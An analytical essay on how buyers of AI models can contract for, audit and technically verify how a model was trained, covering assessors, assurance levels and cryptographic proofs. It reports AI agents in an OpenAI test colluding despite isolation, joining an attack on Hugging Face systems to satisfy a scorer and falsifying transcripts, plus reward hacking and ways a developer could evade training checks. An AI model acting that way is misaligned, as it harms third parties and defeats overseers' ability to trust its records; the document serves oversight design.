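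A warranty that a system card is accurate covers only what the card says. Anthropic's card for the 5.1 models has a single sentence on post-training, so a warranty of it would cover very little of that process. Developers might also respond to such warranties by publishing less, which would hurt researchers and the public as well as customers. The buyer could reduce that risk by asking the developer to warrant only a few specific statements, such as a claim that no grader received the chain of thought, and leaving the rest of the discussion out of the contract.

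### Bargaining power and the Anthropic dispute

Even a very large customer may not get the terms it wants. In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon both bargained hard in a dispute over how the military could use Claude, though the dispute did not concern how Anthropic trained it.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a timeline based on the appeals court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24, he gave Anthropic three days to accept this language, and the company refused. In early March, he formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

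The Pentagon did not want a private company deciding which lawful operations could go ahead. It also had practical concerns. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. The Pentagon and Anthropic had also disagreed about whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation already under way. Anthropic maintained that its Pentagon contracts had never included mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Tillipman notes that contractors routinely restrict the government's use of their products.

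Courts have disagreed too. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier but not to punish Anthropic for refusing its terms. In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold Claude's exclusion under a 2018 supply chain law. It found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

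The threat of exclusion didn't make Anthropic accept the term, but the Pentagon got similar wording from OpenAI, which announced a deal within hours of the designation. A buyer who wants training inspections will likewise do better by having several acceptable suppliers than by threatening one. Switching suppliers can be hard, though, and military commanders reportedly depended on Claude so heavily that the administration was prepared to use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready.

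Tillipman also worries that companies will now accept whatever terms the government proposes, even bad ones, rather than risk the same treatment. A developer that agreed to inspections out of fear could still dispute every request to inspect. It would have more reason to cooperate if a single inspection could win it a group of customers.

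## Third-party assessors

A right to inspect training records is of little use to a buyer who can't understand them, and few buyers could tell whether a grader rewarded deception. Developers also will not want dozens of customers reading their grader code. An outside assessor that inspects the records and reports its findings can address both problems. The buyer then relies on the assessor's word instead of the developer's, which is an improvement only if the assessor sees enough of the records and has no reason to distort its findings.

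### From appointment to report

Suppose a bank has a warranty that graders received the model's chain of thought in no more than 0.1% of reinforcement learning episodes. An assessment of that warranty might go like this:

1. The bank picks an assessor from a list that it and the developer agreed when they signed. The assessor discloses any shares, past jobs or paid work that connect it to the developer.
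2. The bank, the developer and the assessor sign an engagement agreement. It quotes the warranty, lists the records the assessor may read and settles what the report may contain.
3. The developer confirms in writing which records exist. The assessor checks them against the fingerprints an outsider already holds, and checks that they belong to the version the bank uses.
4. The assessor draws a random sample, reads it on the developer's computers and interviews the engineers who built the graders.
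5. In three of the sampled episodes, a grader for office tasks received reasoning text. The assessor traces this to a bug and uses the full log to count every episode it affected, which comes to 170,000 out of 100 million.
6. The developer reads a draft. It can correct factual errors and ask the assessor to remove trade secrets, but it can't change the conclusion.
7. The bank gets a signed report that the warranty is false, because graders received reasoning text in 0.17% of episodes.

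The bank has a figure to compare with the contract and a witness who can explain it to an arbitrator, without having seen any episodes. The engagement agreement should let the assessor testify, since an ordinary confidentiality agreement might prevent it.

A developer could also obstruct the work at step 4. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, recommends that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors already do. A contract can give that inference legal effect by treating an unjustified refusal as evidence of a breach.

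Assessors need a definite claim to check. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, thinks much of the talk about auditing AI companies is premature. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) points out that companies rarely make structured claims about safety that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around such claims. A training warranty is already such a claim, but it addresses only part of Cotra's objection, because no assessor has a settled method for checking a promise like "the Model is not scheming".

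### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much the auditor sees and how much the auditor accepts without checking. The costs are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Time | Access that bears on training | What the auditor can still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the model, its chain of thought, and the company's written statements about training | Differences between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
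| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Samples of training logs, parts of the training data, records of computing use, and interviews across the company | Problems outside the samples, hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data, detailed logs, and authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
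| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections, with several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

A January 2026 paper recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It described AAL-3 as very difficult at the time and AAL-4 as infeasible.

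The lower two levels can catch mistakes but are unlikely to catch fraud. This limitation is less serious because the known cases of graders receiving reasoning text at Anthropic and OpenAI were, as far as anyone knows, mistakes. An AAL-1 audit would probably still have missed them. At that level the auditor largely accepts the company's statements without checking them, and Anthropic's first answer to METR in 2025 was that the training pressure on the chain of thought was negligible.

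If the developer is careless but not dishonest, the duties from earlier sections need roughly these levels:

| Duty | Lowest useful level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on lies in tests | AAL-1 | The assessor can run the tests itself |
| Ban on grading reasoning | AAL-2 | It needs a sample of exact grader inputs |
| Cap on outcome-only scoring | AAL-2 | It needs run configurations and scored episodes |
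| Limit on reward hacking | AAL-2 | It needs a random sample of training episodes |
| Honesty training by a set method | AAL-2 | It needs grader code and a sample of episodes |
| Minimum spending on honesty training | AAL-2 | It needs records of computing use |
| Register of reward sources | AAL-2 for the entries, AAL-3 for completeness | A sample won't reveal a run the assessor doesn't know about |

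If the developer might be lying, every duty except the first needs AAL-3. For the first duty, the assessor would see the test results for itself, although a dishonest developer could train for the tests. For AAL-2 to work, the contract should specify that the assessor chooses the "samples" of training logs that Brundage and colleagues list among the auditor's materials.

A full AAL-2 audit includes a lot of work that a training clause doesn't need, such as trying to make the model misbehave and reviewing how the company decides on releases. An assessor checking only one warranty could probably do it for much less than $1 million. Even at the full price, 50 buyers splitting the cost would pay $20,000 each.

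Brundage and colleagues also want audit conclusions to expire when the system changes, because a report on a company's safeguards may be out of date within weeks. Findings about training last longer, because a developer can't change which graders it has already used. A report on how a particular version was trained stays valid until someone fine-tunes that version again.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

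The name of the lowest level comes from accounting, where the wording of an opinion depends on how much work the accountant did. For reasonable assurance, the accountant gathers enough evidence to state a positive opinion. For limited assurance, the accountant does less, mostly asking questions and looking for anything odd, and states only that nothing suspicious turned up. For the bank's warranty, the two conclusions might read:

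> Reasonable: In our opinion, graders received the Model's chain of thought in no more than 0.1% of episodes.

A limited assurance conclusion would read, "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that graders received the Model's chain of thought in more than 0.1% of episodes."

An assessor who had interviewed two engineers and read no logs could honestly sign the second. Brundage and colleagues' sample conclusions follow the same pattern. At AAL-1 the auditor "found no evidence" of a dangerous ability, while at AAL-2 it "confirmed" that the company had followed its own release procedure.

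The difference between limited and reasonable assurance matters most when the assessor finds no faults, because only reasonable assurance then gives the buyer much evidence of compliance. If the assessor finds 170,000 faulty episodes, the buyer can prove a breach under either form. Accountants don't attach a fixed probability to "reasonable", but a training contract can. For example, it can require a sample large enough to give 95% confidence that the fault rate is within the limit.

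Some duties can be checked without an opinion from the assessor. Accountants also write reports on agreed procedures, for which they carry out a list of steps and state the results. A buyer could ask the assessor to search every grader input for reasoning text and report the number of matches. This is cheaper than an opinion and leaves little to dispute, but the buyer takes the risk that the steps were the wrong ones.

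### Access to the model and access to its records

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) divides what outside evaluators get into access to the model, information about it, and time. With black-box access, an evaluator can only query the model and read its output. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal workings, and white-box access adds all of them and allows fine-tuning. Time ranges from none before release to more than 20 business days. Evaluators often get little time. For example, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

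Charnock and colleagues combine these into three access levels. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. (The ALs are unrelated to the AALs, despite the similar names.) They think the levels match the standards for "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which doesn't define the word.

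The levels work well for finding out before release whether a model could do something dangerous, but less well for a training clause, because each level ties access to the model to information about it. A contract that required AL3 would make the developer give access to its weights, its most valuable asset, to settle a question about grader inputs. The drafter should use the three headings without the combined levels. For the bank's warranty, that could mean full access to the grader records, no access to the weights, and 20 business days.

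Charnock and colleagues also warn that evaluators who work for several developers could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Few organisations can do this work, so a developer might well share an assessor with its main competitor. Assigning different staff to each developer would help, if the assessor has enough people.

### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. They would check that the company kept its safety commitments and help assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. A buyer with a training warranty would want an assessor to do similar work.

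Anthropic announced in October that it had begun working with a team from METR. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information about training is too commercially sensitive to publish, so the company wants evaluators to see it and share evidence and reasoned conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can't veto the team's publications but can require redactions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

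Those redactions have already been extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

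The chair of a UK parliamentary committee then asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, declined in a letter of 4 December to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". A customer without a contractual right to the evidence would probably get the same answer. A public finding of breach with the evidence removed would be enough to start a dispute over a training warranty but perhaps not to win it, so the contract should guarantee that a court or arbitrator can see the full version.

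In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is the wrong body for the job because it is too small and too close to Anthropic, and because Anthropic can revoke its authority. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them.

METR has nevertheless contradicted Anthropic in public. METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on whether its models could automate research, and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's claim of very low risk. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that had appeared since. METR also drew on non-public evidence from its earlier review of another Anthropic report,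 including five passages missing from that report's public version and answers to more than two dozen questions.

That record does more to ease the concern that assessors are too close to developers than the concern that they lack authority. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR would probably have no legal way to stop it. A sales contract could change that, because the developer would owe its customer a duty to admit an assessor.

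### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four outside organisations that will work inside the company.

| Assessor | Subject | Published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether training encouraged it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire, which studies models' internal activity | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |
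| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Samples of model versions, training episodes and monitoring records |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | How well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception and reward hacking | Six weeks from early December, with one public report |

Apollo Research's work comes closest to checking a training clause. The first of the four claims it will examine is that "Training did not incentivize subversion." For this it gets training data, intermediate versions of models and records of how OpenAI intervened in training, according to passages quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits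 publicly as essential to the arrangement.

The rule on interviews is stricter. Apollo Research can't publish what an employee tells it unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo Research can disclose the refusal. The rule keeps useful evidence out of the reports, but a formal statement from the company is more useful to a buyer than an engineer's recollection because the company would find it much harder to disown later.

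Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest set of terms. Transluce will see raw chains of thought and many transcripts from past training runs. It takes no fee, though OpenAI pays for the computing. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access, and Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. That would be a problem for a buyer whose model was trained on an internal model's outputs, because the public report would leave out the results about that internal model.

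Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-level access. Transluce says its access isn't comparable. By the standards of Brundage and colleagues, Apollo Research's four months and training records look like AAL-2 for the questions it covers. Transluce's six weeks are closer to AAL-1 in length, though its access was better.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have given customers any right to rely on these reports. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and everyone else will get the public version. The assessors' questions also differ from those a contract raises. Apollo Research could find that training did not encourage subversion even if a few graders had received reasoning text, and a buyer with a warranty against such grading would not learn of the breach. A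 buyer can still use the reports by asking the developer to warrant that it gave the assessor complete and accurate information about the model being sold.

### The inquiry into OpenAI's July 2026 incident

An earlier inquiry shows what outsiders can learn in a short time. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research to examine the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with each other, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would score them. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test.

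The investigators could explain this because they had the agents' raw reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts. It showed agents preoccupied with a scorer and going to great lengths to satisfy a check that OpenAI had not built. This fits the concern that reinforcement learning can teach models to care about graders, but it doesn't show that training caused the behaviour, because the investigators were studying a test and not the training before it. OpenAI had excluded earlier incidents during training from the inquiry.

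So outside access revealed a good deal about what the agents were trying to do but very little about how OpenAI had trained them. A buyer who wants to know how a model was trained has to include training in the scope from the start. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the incident, which arose much earlier in development. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model involved as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release.

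An inspection right in a contract should include a right to return. OpenAI first planned for the inquiry's investigators to spend two days on site, but they ended up with six. In their first report, the investigators questioned how OpenAI had put the data together, and in their second they noted gaps in it. OpenAI invited them back after each report, and the second time it supplied a fuller set of transcripts. An assessor limited to a single two-day visit would have reached its conclusions from incomplete data.

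Even the fuller set was missing some activity, and the agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. Developers should therefore store training records where the model in training can't alter them. The transcripts were also so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable.

OpenAI published its own account on the same day. It ran to 37 pages, compared with 91 for the outside analysis (Fortune, 2026). METR had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and did not set out to confirm it, so readers shouldn't take either as an endorsement of the other.

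METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. It disclosed that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions. But an assessor that needs the developer's goodwill for access has something to lose from an unwelcome finding, even if it is unpaid.

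### Who chooses and pays the assessor

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), in which the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan report a two-year randomised trial with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. The state required these plants to have their pollution audited, and each plant normally chose and paid its own auditor.

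For about half the plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution, when 59% actually did. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. In response, plants cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters.

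Under the ordinary system, a plant in violation had only about a 12% chance of being reported (7 divided by 59), even if every plant that auditors reported really was over the limit. By Scott and Triantis's formula, the penalty would have to be more than eight times the cost of complying before compliance was worthwhile. A developer that expected an equally lenient assessor would make the same calculation about its graders.

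It isn't clear how much of this applies to AI. The Gujarat auditors were commercial firms competing for fees, whereas METR and Transluce are nonprofits that refuse payment from the companies they assess. The method for measuring smoke is also settled, while two honest assessors could disagree about whether an attempt was reward hacking. And a regulator could punish the plants, but a report on training has consequences only if the contract specifies them.

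However, the conflict of interest is similar. OpenAI chose its four assessors and approves Transluce's staff, and the assessors need OpenAI's permission to continue. Brundage and colleagues want the field to stop letting companies pick and pay their own auditors before it grows much larger. Until then, they suggest that no auditor should depend heavily on one client. Accountants often set the limit for one client at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, which may be too low for an industry with so few clients.

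A group of buyers could copy most of the Gujarat arrangement. They could choose the assessor themselves, pay a fixed fee from a common fund and hire a second assessor to repeat part of the work. Random assignment would be hardest to copy, because there may be only three or four qualified assessors and most of them already work with the developers.

Repeating an assessor's work is easier for training than for pollution, because a log doesn't change between visits. Suppose the first assessor reads 3,000 episodes, misses or ignores 30 faulty ones and reports no faults. A second assessor then rereads a random fifth of the episodes. Each faulty episode has an 80% chance of being left out of that sample, so the chance that all 30 are left out is $0.8^{30}$, or about 0.1%. An assessor who expects this second reading has a strong reason to be careful. The pollution trial introduced repeat measurements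 at the same time as a new way of choosing and paying auditors, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the improvement.

### When the assessor gets it wrong

If an assessor misses a breach, the developer is still liable under its warranty. The buyer may also want to recover from the assessor, for instance if the buyer paid for a model it would otherwise have rejected and the developer's liability has a low cap. Recovery from the assessor is straightforward if the buyer hired it, since the assessor owes the buyer a duty under their contract, but much harder if the developer hired it.

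The leading American case is *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931). An accounting firm certified the books of a rubber importer and supplied 32 copies, knowing that the importer would show them to lenders and others. The books showed a net worth of more than $1 million, but the importer was insolvent. A lender relied on the books, lost its money and sued. New York's highest court held that the firm was not liable to the lender for mere negligence, because a single oversight could otherwise expose accountants to unlimited claims from strangers. The lender could still try to prove fraud, which might include certifying the books without a genuine belief that they were accurate.

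New York now lets a party sue an accountant for negligence if the accountant knew that this particular party would rely on the report for a particular purpose, and did something that linked the two. Many other states go somewhat further and protect a limited group that the accountant knew would receive the report. Courts developed these rules for accountants, and how they would treat an AI assessor is uncertain. A customer who had only read a public report by METR or Apollo Research would probably lose under either rule, because the assessor wrote it for the general public.

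The buyer can avoid the problem by getting the assessor's agreement in advance:

> The Assessor knows that the Buyer will rely on the Report in deciding whether to buy and keep using the Model, and owes the Buyer a duty of reasonable care in preparing the Report. The Assessor's total liability to all buyers of the Model is limited to $5 million, except for fraud.

The liability cap is necessary because a single claim from a bank could ruin a small nonprofit. Accountants often set the cap as a multiple of their fee, which doesn't work for an assessor that charges nothing. The buyers could instead pay for insurance up to the cap. Brundage and colleagues favour legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, as long as it doesn't leave victims with nobody to sue.

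Liability also affects what assessors are willing to write. An assessor that could face a $5 million claim for a mistaken clean report will want to offer only limited assurance, or to base its opinion on so many assumptions that the buyer can't rely on it. The buyer should therefore settle the wording of the opinion in the engagement agreement, before the assessor knows what the records contain.

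## Technical proofs of how a model was trained

An assessor who reads a developer's records still has to trust that they are genuine. Technical proofs replace some of that trust with checks a computer can run. Most of them rely on a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. Altering the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same hash. A developer can therefore commit to a file by giving an outsider its hash, while keeping the contents secret. If the developer later produces a different version, the hashes won't match.

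### Signed attestations

An attestation is a signed statement about a model. The Coalition for Secure AI's guide *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) describes three kinds of claim an attestation can contain. An integrity claim identifies the model's files by their hashes. A provenance claim identifies the process and inputs used to make the model. A property claim covers anything else, such as a test score.

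A training clause needs a provenance claim, which is a statement of how the model was produced. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) say in *Attesting LLM Pipelines* that this claim should cover the data, the training code, the software environment, the main settings, the hardware, and the run's times and logs. Their list has no separate entry for graders, so a contract should add them, along with any filters.

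Signing a model takes little time or money. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) describes a free tool for models of any size. In the tool's published timings, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, a 14-gigabyte model with about 7 billion parameters took 2.1 seconds to sign and 1.8 seconds to check. At that rate, signing a two-terabyte model would take about five minutes.

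The checker confirms that the files match their hashes and that the right party signed. Neither check shows that the claim is true. If a producer signs a false claim, CoSAI suggests that users trust that producer less in future. A buyer can do better by making the attestation a warranty, and the hash then identifies the version the warranty covers.

A signature or hash can only reveal changes made after it was created. NVIDIA signs its models just before publishing them, which lets users detect later tampering but does not document how the models were trained. Similarly, if a developer first hashes its logs a year after a run, the hash cannot show whether someone edited them during that year.

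One solution is to have the training platform write the record. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform where users submit data, a model and settings, and the platform runs the training, hashes everything and signs the result. Each record took about 0.4 seconds to produce, whether the training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. But the demonstration used small models on one consumer graphics chip, and the platform bans custom code because users could use it to falsify the record. A frontier developer's graders are custom code, so someone would first have to vet them and build them into the platform.

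### Replaying random segments

A checker can also repeat part of the training and see whether it gets the same result. But different chips round numbers differently, so the results will not match exactly even when both runs are done honestly.

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measures how much honest runs differ and treats any larger difference as cheating. The starting model, data, settings and random seeds are public before training begins. The company doing the training saves snapshots at regular intervals and commits to them when it finishes. A random draw selects the segments to check only after that commitment. The checkers rerun each segment from its opening snapshot. They then compare the gradient (the direction in which the next update would push the weights) at their own endpoint with the gradient at the committed one.

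The method caught every attack the researchers tried, including skipped data and an attempt to alter the model while staying within the allowed difference. With fixed settings, it wrongly rejected at most 0.43% of honest segments. It increased the computation needed for training by 14.3%. The largest language model they tested had 4 billion parameters, of which they trained up to about 1 billion.

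As with sampled episodes, rare deviations are easy to miss. Replaying 50 of a run's 1,000 segments has about a 99% chance of reaching a deviation that affects 80 segments, but only a 5% chance of reaching one that affects a single segment.

Replay has three drawbacks for a training clause. First, it repeats honest mistakes. If a bug in the declared code passes reasoning text to a grader, the rerun will do the same and the results will match. The checker therefore has to inspect what the grader receives as well as compare the results.

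Su and colleagues tested ordinary training on fixed examples, but in reinforcement learning the model writes its own attempts, and a rounding difference that changes one word can lead to a completely different attempt. A checker would probably have to accept the logged attempts and rerun only the scoring and the weight updates.

Third, the checkers need the snapshots and the data, and the method doesn't keep these private. A frontier developer would probably insist that any replay take place on its own computers.

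### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the secret data it used. For training, the developer commits to the data and the weights, and the proof covers the arithmetic of each step. The checker needs neither the weights nor a large computer.

Producing the proof takes the most computation. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system called Kaizen needs 882 seconds to prove one training step for an image model with 10 million parameters. Liang and colleagues consider it impractical to prove every training step of a large language model with current techniques.

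The largest demonstration so far, *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), proves fine-tuning steps for models of up to 13 billion parameters. These steps change only small added matrices, called adapters, which takes less computation than training the whole model. For one 13-billion-parameter model, preparing the commitments for one step on a single example took 554 seconds, proving the step took another 249 seconds, and checking the proof took less than four seconds. At that rate, preparing and proving 1,000 steps with 64 examples each would take almost 600 days on one chip. A developer could divide the work among many chips, but a frontier model is much larger, and reinforcement learning usually involves far more than 64,000 attempts.

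The proofs also work with whole numbers, while ordinary training uses decimals. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) notes that converting a model for a proof can change its output. A developer might therefore have to train in the format that the proof requires, or accept that the proof covers a slightly different computation.

### Records from trusted hardware

Some processors have an area designed to keep even the computer's owner from reading or changing what is inside. The processor can sign a record of the code that ran there, using a key that never leaves the processor.

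*Atlas* (2025) uses such processors to record training. It hashes everything that enters and leaves each stage, and the processor signs the hashes together with a description of the software. A checker verifies the signature and compares the hashes with the expected ones. In preliminary tests, this slowed training by less than 8%. The largest models tested were rerankers, which sort search results, built on language models with about 2 billion parameters. The prototype did not include signed records from graphics chips, which do most of the arithmetic in training a large model.

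Hardware makers have since narrowed that gap. According to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026*, NVIDIA's new rack is the first to extend this protection to all the processors in a rack and the links between them. NVIDIA says the rack holds 72 graphics chips and is in full production. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises nearly the same speed with encryption as without it, but this is a vendor's claim, not a measurement of how much encryption slows training. A training run on 100,000 chips would need about 1,400 such racks, and someone would have to combine their records into one.

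The bigger problem is that *Atlas* assumes nobody attacks the hardware physically or extracts secrets through side channels such as timing or power use. But in a dispute about training, the suspect may own the building that houses the machines. Allen and colleagues describe side-channel weaknesses as a recurring problem and consider trusted hardware suitable only if users can trust the operator to some extent.

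| | What the developer commits to | What the checker confirms | Cost | Largest demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed attestation | Hashes of the model, code, data and settings | The files match and the right party signed | Seconds | 7 billion parameters for signing a model, much smaller for recording its training |
| Replay | The starting model, data, settings and regular snapshots | Random segments give nearly the same result when rerun | 14.3% more computing | 4 billion parameters, about 1 billion of them trained |
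| Zero-knowledge proof | The data and weights | The arithmetic of each step | About 13 minutes per example per step | 13 billion parameters, with only adapters trained |
| Trusted hardware | Hashes of what enters and leaves each stage | A processor signed for the code that ran | Under 8% more time | 2 billion parameters |

### A worked example: keeping reasoning away from a grader

Suppose a contract forbids graders to receive the chain of thought. The developer plans a run of 20,000 training steps with 4,096 episodes each.

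Before the run, the developer gives an escrow agent a hash of its grader code and of the assembler, the program that prepares each grader's input. For every episode, it logs the reasoning, the rest of the attempt, the exact grader input and the score. After each training step, it hashes each of that step's 4,096 records, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. It sends the root to the agent immediately. All 20,000 roots together take up less than a megabyte. If the developer later discovers a fault, it cannot edit the log to hide it unnoticed.

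After training, the assessor draws episodes at random. For each one, the developer supplies the record and the 12 other hashes needed to recompute that step's root, which shows that the record was in the original log. The assessor then runs the committed code and checks that

$$A(r, y) = g, \qquad A(r', y) = g, \qquad G(g) = s$$

where $A$ is the assembler, $r$ is the model's reasoning, $y$ is the rest of the attempt, $g$ is the logged grader input, $G$ is the grader and $s$ is the logged score. The replacement reasoning, $r'$, is text that the assessor makes up.

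The first equation confirms that the committed code produced the logged input. The second tests the promise itself by checking that the grader's input stays the same when the reasoning changes. The third confirms the score.

This version of Redwood Research's replacement test takes less computation because it checks for a change in the grader's input rather than in its score. An assembler is usually an ordinary program that gives the same output every time, so the assessor doesn't need thousands of repeated scorings. The test also avoids the false alarm that a text search would raise if the model copied a sentence of its reasoning into a comment in a program it wrote. The comment is part of $y$, so the grader is allowed to see it.

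Trying only one replacement can miss code that leaks reasoning only in certain cases, such as when an attempt runs out of time. So the assessor should try several replacements and read the assembler's code.

A frontier developer could do all of this today. One machine running at the signing tool's speed could hash 40 terabytes of episodes in less than two hours. Rerunning an assembler or a set of program tests also takes little compute. Graders that are models take more compute to rerun and may not give exactly the same score twice, so the third equation would need a tolerance.

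The assessor might even do the check without reading any episodes. Allen and colleagues describe ZkAudit, a system in which a developer first commits to its data and weights and proves that the weights came from training on that data. An auditor can later request the result of any calculation on them, with a zero-knowledge proof that the result is correct. One such calculation could test whether the grader's input stays the same if the reasoning is blank. The proof should be manageable because an assembler does far less arithmetic than a training step. But the ZkAudit demonstration used an image model with 3.5 million parameters, and someone would have to adapt the design to reinforcement learning logs.

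With current tools, a checker cannot confirm at frontier scale that the logged scores are the ones that changed the weights. A dishonest developer could log scores from a grader that does not read the reasoning while training on scores from one that does, and all three equations would still hold. To rule this out, the checker would have to replay the weight updates, verify a proof of them, or rely on a hardware record of the whole run. None of the demonstrations above did this for reinforcement learning on a frontier model.

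This matters more to a buyer worried about fraud than to one worried about carelessness. The accidental grading at Anthropic and OpenAI involved no second set of scores, as far as anyone knows, and the second equation would have exposed it in any affected episode. Hashes and a random sample therefore give most of the benefit to a buyer worried about carelessness, but a buyer worried about fraud still needs a human assessor with broad access.

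### What a valid proof leaves open

Even a complete and valid proof would not show that the reward was well designed. A developer could prove that it used a particular training environment, and that environment could still reward the model for guessing "admin123". Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for data, since their platform would accept a harmful dataset as long as the files were valid.

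The usual proposal is to attach evidence about quality to the record. An assessor could review each grader and sign a property claim containing the findings, which current signing tools can record. The developer could also prove how well the finished model performs. In Liang and colleagues' system, the developer commits to the weights before an auditor picks the test material, then proves the model's score without revealing the weights. They estimate that the proof takes 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model and a 512-token passage, based on separate timings of the main operations. Committing to the weights first prevents the developer from fitting the model to the test. But the score, like the result of any output test, is weak evidence about the reward, so someone still has to judge the reward itself.

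A proof about one run also doesn't rule out an earlier, unrecorded run. The developer could train a model with a forbidden grader, then start a second run from those weights, follow every rule, and make only true statements about the second run.

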